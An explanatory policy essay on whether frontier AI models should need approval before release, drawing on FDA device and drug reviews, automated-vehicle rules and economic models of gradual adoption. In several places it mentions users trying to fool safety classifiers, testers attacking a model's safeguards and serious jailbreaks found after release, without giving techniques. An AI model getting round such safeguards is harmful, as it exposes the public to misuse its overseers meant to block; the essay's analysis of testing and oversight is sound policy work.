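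The FDA's authority over a product built on a large language model depends on the product's intended use, not on the model's size or its scores on medical exams. Software that reads scans or tells patients what disease they have is generally a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement carries a lot of weight but isn't decisive, because the FDA can also consider advertising and other evidence of what a company intends.

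Under a 2016 law, software that gives doctors recommendations does not count as a medical device if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the doctor can independently check the reasons for them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the law, saying it did not intend to enforce device rules against an otherwise eligible program that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A language model that summarises treatment guidelines and links to them may therefore reach hospitals without FDA review.

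A therapy chatbot is harder to test than AI that reads a medical image. In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot that would provide therapy to adults with depression. By then the agency had authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, but no generative AI device for mental health. A retinal test gives one of a few answers about one image, whereas a therapy chatbot might give good advice for twenty messages and respond badly to a suicidal remark in the next. Testers would have to examine whole conversations, with no limit on what patients might say.

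Many companies will also build such devices on models they don't own, a problem the FDA raised in a paper for the committee's November 2024 meeting. If the developer changes the model after a device has passed its tests, the device may behave differently, and its maker may not know why. The device maker can avoid this by keeping a fixed version of the model, if the developer agrees to keep supplying it. A change control plan could cover the move to a newer version only if the device maker can describe the change well enough in advance.

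### When there is no road or diagnosis

Vehicle and medical regulators limit what a product will be used for before they test it. They can then compare it with a competent driver or a doctor's diagnosis and count its mistakes. Each vehicle manufacturer has to state the conditions in which its system will drive, even though the UN rules cover many kinds of automated vehicle and Professor Siddartha Khastgir calls them "use-case agnostic" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A general-purpose model has no such limits, and no human profession is a benchmark for everything it can do.

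Other road users seldom try to make a robotaxi crash, so its driving last month is a fair guide to its driving next month on the same streets. Some users of an AI model try to defeat its safeguards, so millions of safe conversations are weaker evidence of future safety than the same number of safe miles.

Developers can set their own boundary by controlling access. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers, which limits who can use the model and for what purpose, much as a service area limits where a robotaxi can drive. The limits on a model are harder to enforce because they depend partly on classifiers that users can try to fool, while a car's location is easy to check.

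NHTSA's adjustable authorisation would work well for a hosted model. A regulator could approve particular functions for particular groups, and widen the approval as evidence came in, without reviewing the whole model every time. California's power to move a company back a step would also be useful, since officials could withdraw a model's hacking functions while customers kept the rest. Both depend on someone deciding in advance what evidence justifies the next step, and on access to that evidence. The Cruise case is a good reason for someone other than the company to hold some of it.

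A change control plan would have to list tests instead of expected changes. The developer and the regulator would agree which tests to repeat after every update and which results would require a new review. For example, if the limit were success in 5 per cent of attempts at a simulated network attack, an update that scored 2 per cent could go ahead, but one that scored 9 per cent would need a new review. The tests might not cover every danger, so the regulator would need the power to add more.

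Incident reporting is the easiest tool to transfer to general-purpose AI, because nobody has to define a product's purpose before reporting that it caused harm. The reports would be more useful if developers also disclosed how much people used the model. American crash totals lack the equivalent figure, which is miles driven. Some AI incidents would be harder to detect than car crashes, which leave physical damage, because a developer may never learn that its model helped someone plan a crime.

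Developers can also make a safety case for AI that isn't built for a specific task such as driving or diagnosis, but it is harder to judge. A car maker argues that its system drives at least as well as a competent person. The developer of a general-purpose model has to name the harms it is worried about, argue about each one separately, and persuade the reviewer that the list omits nothing important.

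Regulators can still approve the products that companies build on these models, as the AI Now Institute prefers, and they should do so when a product makes a medical claim or drives a car. These reviews would catch many ordinary failures. But a regulator could approve every medical and driving product built on a model without anyone checking whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

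## Whether approving first speeds or delays safe release

If a country required approval for the models underlying these products, critics would expect later releases and supporters would expect safer ones. Both could be right, because the public might wait longer for a model's release but get a safe version of it sooner.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in May and releases it in June without a review. Attackers find a serious flaw in July, the developer withdraws the model, and a repaired version returns in October. If a review had found the flaw first, the developer would have repaired the model and released it in August. The first release would have come two months later, but the public would have had a safe model two months sooner. If the model had no serious flaw, or the reviewers missed it, the wait until August would not have made the model any safer.

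Measuring the time to a safe release requires a definition of "safe enough". Researchers can easily count the days until a regulator approves a product, but they need a standard, or years of accident records, to tell when it became safe. Most of the evidence from other industries is therefore about the time to approval.

### A break-even test

A review is worth having when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the benefits it costs:

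p × d × H > b × T + (1 − p) × f × W

On the left, p is the probability that a serious defect remains after the developer's own tests, d is the chance that the review catches it, and H is the harm the defect would do. On the right, b is the benefit people lose for each month of delay and T is the number of months. The chance that the review blocks a model with no serious defect is f, and W is what people lose when that happens.

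In an example with invented numbers, a model has a 2 per cent chance of a serious defect that would do $20 billion of harm, and a review catches half of such defects. The review therefore prevents an expected 0.02 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $200 million, of harm. It takes two months, and each month of delay costs $50 million, for a total of $100 million. It also wrongly blocks 5 per cent of sound models, at a cost of $600 million each, which adds about $29 million in expected costs. The review is worth having because its total cost of about $129 million is less than the $200 million of harm it is expected to prevent.

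If the tests catch only 30 per cent of serious defects, the review prevents $120 million of harm but still costs $129 million, so the country would be better off without it. The review breaks even when the tests catch about 32 per cent.

Some of these quantities are easy to overstate. Customers usually keep the old model while they wait for the new one, so b is only the difference between the two models. H is usually smaller for a hosted model because the developer can withdraw it, so the same review is easier to justify for open weights.

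The test also doesn't account for how companies respond to a review. A developer that expects outsiders to examine its model may take more care, or it may submit a rough version and let officials find the faults.

For catastrophes, the answer depends almost entirely on a guess about how likely a catastrophic defect is, because nobody can measure such small probabilities for a new model. Suppose the harm would be $10 trillion and the review catches half of the defects that could cause it. If the probability of such a defect is 1 in 10,000, the review prevents $500 million of expected harm and is clearly worth having. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the review prevents $50 million and is not worth having.

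### Steps in sequence and in parallel

The length of the delay depends heavily on which steps have to wait for others. The first European AI standard took 41 months. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released Astra to its first customers eight weeks after releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. At that pace, a developer could release more than twenty models in those 41 months. Even with a new model every 10 to 15 months, it could release about three.

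A country therefore can't write a new standard for each model. It needs one that will still make sense several models later, and a performance standard has the best chance of doing so. The main text could set the required result, such as the highest acceptable rate of successful attacks, and a small group could update the list of test tasks in an annex.

The steps in a single review can overlap too. Suppose a developer needs six weeks for its own tests, outside testers need five, and officials need four to decide. If each waits for the one before, the model comes out after 15 weeks, nine of them because of the review. If the outside testers start when the developer does, they finish first, and the review adds only the officials' four weeks.

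If the developer and the outside testers work in parallel, and the developer finds a fault in week five and retrains the model, the testers may have spent five weeks on a version nobody will release. Even if they had to start again after the developer finished, the process would take 15 weeks, the same as in sequence, although the developer or the government would have paid for the tests twice.

A shorter delay also makes weaker tests worthwhile. In the break-even example, a review that took one month instead of two would need to catch only about 20 per cent of serious defects to justify the delay.

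### Gradual adoption when some harm is permanent

Economists have studied the related question of how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a more productive new one. If a disaster reveals that the new technology is dangerous, some sectors may be unable to switch back.

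Their *Online Appendix* gives a threshold for adoption. Let the new technology produce 1 unit of value a year in some sector, and let the old one produce r. With one scaling constant set to 1, the sector should adopt if the yearly harm it would do when stuck with a dangerous technology is below

L = 1 + (ρ − g_N) × [(1 − r)/(μλη) − r/(ρ − g_O)]

Here μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate of disasters if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less people value future benefits than present ones. The growth rates of the new and old technologies are g_N and g_O.

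Suppose the old technology produces 0.8, the discount rate is 5 per cent, and the new technology grows by 3 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent. A dangerous technology causes a disaster at a rate of 10 per cent a year, and a sector has an even chance of being stuck with it. L is about 0.87 if people think there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, and rises to about 1.27 once they think the chance is 10 per cent. A sector that could do yearly harm equal to its whole output should wait at first and adopt later, while one that could do little harm can adopt at once.

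This is why the best path in the model is gradual. It is also typically convex, which means that adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Faster progress can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, but only when the possible harm is large. If the new technology grew by 4 per cent a year in the example, L would fall from 1.27 to 1.13, because the harm grows along with the technology's productivity.

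The result depends on how people learn. In this model, everyone sees whether a disaster has happened, and what they learn doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. People therefore learn something by waiting, but very slowly. With the numbers above, the estimated danger would take about eight years without a disaster to fall from 20 to 10 per cent. A two-month pause would lower it only to 19.7 per cent. Time alone can't justify a short review of an AI model, so the review's value has to come from the tests that people run during it.

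Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that firms don't bear all the harm they cause. They find that a rule which treats every sector alike helps but is generally not enough. For a general-purpose model, this finding favours different limits for different uses over a single decision to release or block it. Releasing a model to everyone without such limits makes it available to every sector at once, including those that should wait.

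### A limit that the company cannot argue its way past

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) drops the assumption that everyone learns together. In its model, a laboratory learns privately as it develops a technology, and the regulator doesn't know what the laboratory will find out or how quickly. The laboratory always wants to take the technology at least as far as the regulator would, and nobody can undo a step. The regulator wants the rule that gives the best result in the worst case.

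That rule is a fixed fee, F, and a hard quota, Q, on how far the laboratory may go:

charge = F if the laboratory stops at or before Q, and infinite if it goes further.

The level l could stand for the size of a model or how widely a company has released a product. Let U(l) and V(l) be the expected payoffs to the laboratory and the regulator from stopping at level l, based on what both believe at the start. Then Q is the level that maximizes U(l) − U(0) + V(l), and F = U(Q) − U(0), the laboratory's entire expected gain.

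In this example with invented payoffs, Q is 2 and F is 5:

| Level | Laboratory's expected gain | Regulator's expected payoff before the fee | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | −2 | 4 |

The laboratory owes the same fee however far it goes, so the fee gives it no reason to stop early or to carry on after bad news. If the news is bad enough to make the laboratory stop, the regulator would want it to stop too.

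The quota limits a laboratory that grows slightly more confident after each step because nothing has gone wrong yet. Such a laboratory may keep going when a regulator with the same information would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard quota, for example under a tax that rises steadily with each step, this behavior can leave the regulator with arbitrarily bad results. But the quota also stops a laboratory that has excellent evidence of safety, because the regulator can't tell good evidence from mild optimism.

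Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to a regulatory sandbox, because a company can experiment freely inside a boundary. If the regulator learns too, it should move the boundary, but only when its own view of the danger changes. A regulator without its own experts could hardly do this.

The resemblance to real sandboxes is loose, because they do not usually charge a company everything it expects to earn. The fee also affects the best quota, which would fall from 2 to 1 in the table if the regulator valued each dollar of the fee at only 25 cents. The result also assumes that the regulator can't make the laboratory pay later for all the harm it does, perhaps because the laboratory would go bankrupt first.

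Neither model includes a review that takes time or a test that gives the wrong answer. Both support gradual release with firm limits, but a government can't use them to decide whether to spend 30 days examining a particular AI model.

### Published criteria and the cost of going first

Medical devices provide some evidence on what makes a review slow. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the health economist Ariel Stern studied three decades of high-risk devices that the FDA approved. The first device of a new kind spent 34 per cent longer in the approval process than later devices of that kind, a difference of 7.2 months. She estimates that this delay cost at least 7 per cent of the total expense of bringing the device to market.

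*Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014), an earlier version of the research, compares 183 heart devices. Some were the first in a new official category even though the FDA had already approved devices that did the same job. Being first in an official category added about five to seven months to approval, while being the first device to do a given job made no measurable difference, so unfamiliar technology isn't the main explanation for the delay.

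Unclear requirements appear to matter more. The FDA published criteria for four groups of heart devices between 2008 and 2010. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that average approval times then fell by 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents, which release medicine to keep an artery open, and by 2.8 months for heart valves. Stern also compared devices covered by the new criteria with similar devices that were not, and found that the criteria shortened approval by 6.1 months, or 41 per cent.

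The size of this effect is uncertain, because only 15 of the approvals came after the criteria and the FDA chose which devices to write criteria for. The FDA had also already approved four drug-eluting stents by the time it published criteria for them. Stern's results support publishing criteria early, but they can't show that the FDA could have written good criteria before it had seen any devices.

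A company can lose years when it misjudges what a regulator wants. Stern describes the case of Acorn Cardiovascular, which believed in 2002 that it was close to approval for a device that helps shrink enlarged hearts. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million. Such surprises are hardest for small companies to survive, and Stern found that small companies made up a smaller share of pioneers than of followers, though the samples were small.

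Lighter rules can help small companies too. Rogers (2023) found in *Regulating the Innovators* that when the FDA loosened its rules for certain established types of device, innovation increased, most of all among smaller firms and those with less experience of regulation. More firms entered these markets, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. But regulators understood these devices well, and they don't yet understand frontier models to the same degree.

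For AI, I would expect the direction of Stern's result to carry over, but not the 41 per cent.

The 41 per cent figure is for mature devices whose makers already knew roughly how doctors would use them. Frontier developers face a more extreme version of the pioneer's problem, because each new dangerous ability may need tests that nobody has written. Stern measured how long approval took, and faster approval is not necessarily safer.

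### What extra testing is worth

Between 2004 and 2013, the United States required evidence that coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open an artery, were both safe and effective, while the EU required less. This difference created something close to a natural experiment. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2015; journal version 2020), Grennan and Town studied it using monthly records of prices and purchases from 372 American and 416 European hospitals.

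European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 in the United States. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier on average. But about 86 per cent of the American stents had published trial results before they went on sale, compared with 20 per cent of the European ones. Those trials had a median of 1,313 patients for American stents and 280 for European ones.

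Grennan and Town then compared stents already on sale in Europe that were going through American trials with others that weren't. As the trials went on, European doctors used the stents being tested more, and their use became less erratic. The other stents showed little sign of this. But European sales of one promising stent, CoStar, collapsed after a large American trial found it less effective than its rivals.

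Grennan and Town estimate that American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one in their model, and that Europe could have raised total benefits to buyers and makers by 5 to 8 per cent by requiring trials at least six months longer. The slower American system therefore did better overall, even after they accounted for the losses from delay.

Researchers found practically no sign that European doctors learnt about stents from using them, probably because nobody systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient. If monitoring after sale could provide as much information as trials at no extra cost, total benefits would rise by 19 per cent.

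AI developers are better placed to learn from use, because they can record what their hosted models do. This strengthens the case for releasing a model in stages and watching it closely. But ordinary failures would be easier to spot in these records than careful misuse.

The study provides little evidence about disasters. Grennan and Town looked for an unsafe stent on the European market and found none, so they measured the value of knowing how well a product works. A ten-month wait also matters less for a stent than for an AI model that its developer may replace within the year.

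Hollis reports in *FDA Device Regulations* that Grennan and Town were puzzled that European device makers didn't test more voluntarily, since patients would have gained so much from better information. This finding may carry over more easily to AI, because developers may also test too little if most of the benefit goes to other people.

### What happens near a deadline

A deadline protects companies from endless review, but it may push officials to approve products before they are ready. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied this in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Congress had set the FDA target deadlines for reviewing new drugs, which by then were 10 months for standard drugs and 6 months for priority drugs. The researchers used approval times for all new types of drug that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription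 for Error?* (2008). They compared later safety problems, such as withdrawals, in drugs approved just before a deadline and drugs approved at other times.

Drugs approved just before the FDA's deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. They included the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, which both later left the market. The FDA disputed the finding. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among these drugs, but not enough to be statistically significant. The researchers rechecked their work and stood by it.

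The researchers found fewer problems among drugs approved after the deadline than among those approved just before it. If the pattern arose only because difficult drugs take longer to review, the later drugs should have had many problems too. Safety withdrawals are rare, though, so a few drugs can change the result a lot. The study gives good reason to worry about deadlines, but it doesn't precisely measure the harm they do.

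*Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices* (Stern, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) found that reports of harm were more likely for high-risk heart devices that had shorter reviews. This correlation doesn't show that a longer review would have prevented the harm.

Deadline pressure could work differently for AI. No law forces the FDA to meet its targets, and a drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the review ran out of time. Officials would have less reason to approve a model they doubted, because they could let the deadline pass, but the public would then get a model that nobody had finished checking.

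Carpenter and his colleagues wanted more staff and less reliance on deadlines. Psychiatric Times quotes their view that this would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk. An AI testing centre with a budget of $10 million a year would need to hire many people before it could test that claim.

### Waiting for a better car

The RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves studied the harm of setting the safety standard too high. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), they compared allowing automated cars onto the road once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They ran 500 scenarios for how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve.

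Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that releasing the vehicles earlier saved more lives over 15 years than waiting did in nearly every scenario. Over 30 years, waiting saved no lives in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

In one year shortly before the study came out, about 35,200 people died on American roads. If a tenth of all driving moved to cars that were 10 per cent safer, about 350 fewer people would die each year, or 1,760 over five years. Waiting five years for better cars would mean those 1,760 extra deaths and no benefit, unless waiting also made the cars improve faster. Kalra and Groves expect waiting to slow improvement, because cars improve through driving.

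Their argument applies well to uses of AI where mistakes are common, small and separate. If a model gives slightly better medical information than people can get now, delaying it until it is nearly perfect will probably do harm. The argument applies poorly to catastrophic misuse, because one stolen model could help many attackers at once, while a faulty car can kill only the people near it. A year of good average performance wouldn't make up for the harm from such an attack.

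Kalra and Groves also assume that the regulator knows the cars are 10 per cent safer. Proving such a small reduction in fatal crashes by test driving would take billions of miles. Somebody still has to test an AI model before deciding it is good enough to release.

### The AI record

The record for AI is too short and too messy to settle the question. In 2026, the US government interrupted access to two Anthropic models for 18 days and delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days. OpenAI held back a version of Astra for its own reasons. European standards came so late that lawmakers postponed the duties those standards were meant to support. None of these cases shows what would have happened to the same model under a different rule.

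The Fable case is weak evidence for approving first. The model came out in June and returned with a better safeguard in July, but testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards before launch. An approval scheme that relied on the same tests would probably have delayed the release without catching the flaw.

The release of GPT-5.6 is no more informative. The public knows how long OpenAI waited to release the model but not whether officials found anything during that time. If they made OpenAI fix a serious flaw, the delay may have been well worth it.

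A controlled comparison would be hard to arrange. If 10 per cent of frontier releases led to a serious incident and review cut this to 5 per cent, researchers would need about 430 models with review and 430 without for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. At 40 such releases a year, the study would take more than 20 years.

Researchers could learn faster by studying a more common outcome, such as serious jailbreaks. A government could randomly assign models to a two-week or six-week review, with an exception for any model that looked especially dangerous. If outsiders found a serious jailbreak within three months of release in half of the models given the shorter review, and in a quarter of those given the longer one, the comparison would need about 55 models in each group, or less than three years of releases.

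Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that governments may find it easier to reverse rules for AI than rules in other fields, and that they learn from running a scheme. That makes a limited trial less risky, although companies and officials who benefit from a rule may resist giving it up.

### What shortens the path, and what lengthens it

Publishing criteria is the best-supported way to shorten a review. Companies can run the right tests before they apply, and officials don't have to work out what to require for each application. The first version doesn't have to be perfect, because the regulator could correct it after reviewing a few models, as long as it gave developers notice before the new version took effect.

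Early meetings between companies and regulators can help before any criteria exist. Stern recommends that a company and the FDA start discussing a new kind of device well before the company applies, so that they can develop the standard together. An AI developer could ask in February which tests officials will want in June. The danger is that a few large companies would get private advice their rivals never saw. Officials could reduce that risk by publishing the general part of each answer.

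A fixed review deadline helps developers plan if the regulator has enough staff to meet it. The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The law that introduced the deadlines also gave the agency fees from drug companies, so the deadlines may not explain the whole drop.

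Reusing evidence can save time without making the tests weaker. European doctors benefited from American stent trials that Europe hadn't required. Similarly, British, European and American officials could accept one set of results on a model's hacking ability and spend their time on questions those results don't answer. They would need access to the full records, because a mistake in a shared test would mislead all of them.

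Evidence from an older model is harder to reuse. A developer could keep the results for unchanged parts of the system, such as its protection against theft, and repeat the tests of dangerous abilities. Starting a new review for every small update would use up most of the time saved elsewhere.

Some approval delays arise outside testing. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, reports that a typical medical device in Europe takes 19 to 22 months to get from application to certificate. A substantial part of that time is spent before the technical assessment begins and on issuing the certificate after it ends. The figures come from a survey of companies that chose to respond, so they may not be representative. From 2028, each inspection body will have to publish its median time. An AI regulator could do the same from its first year, and report separately how long it spent testing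 models and how long they waited in a queue.
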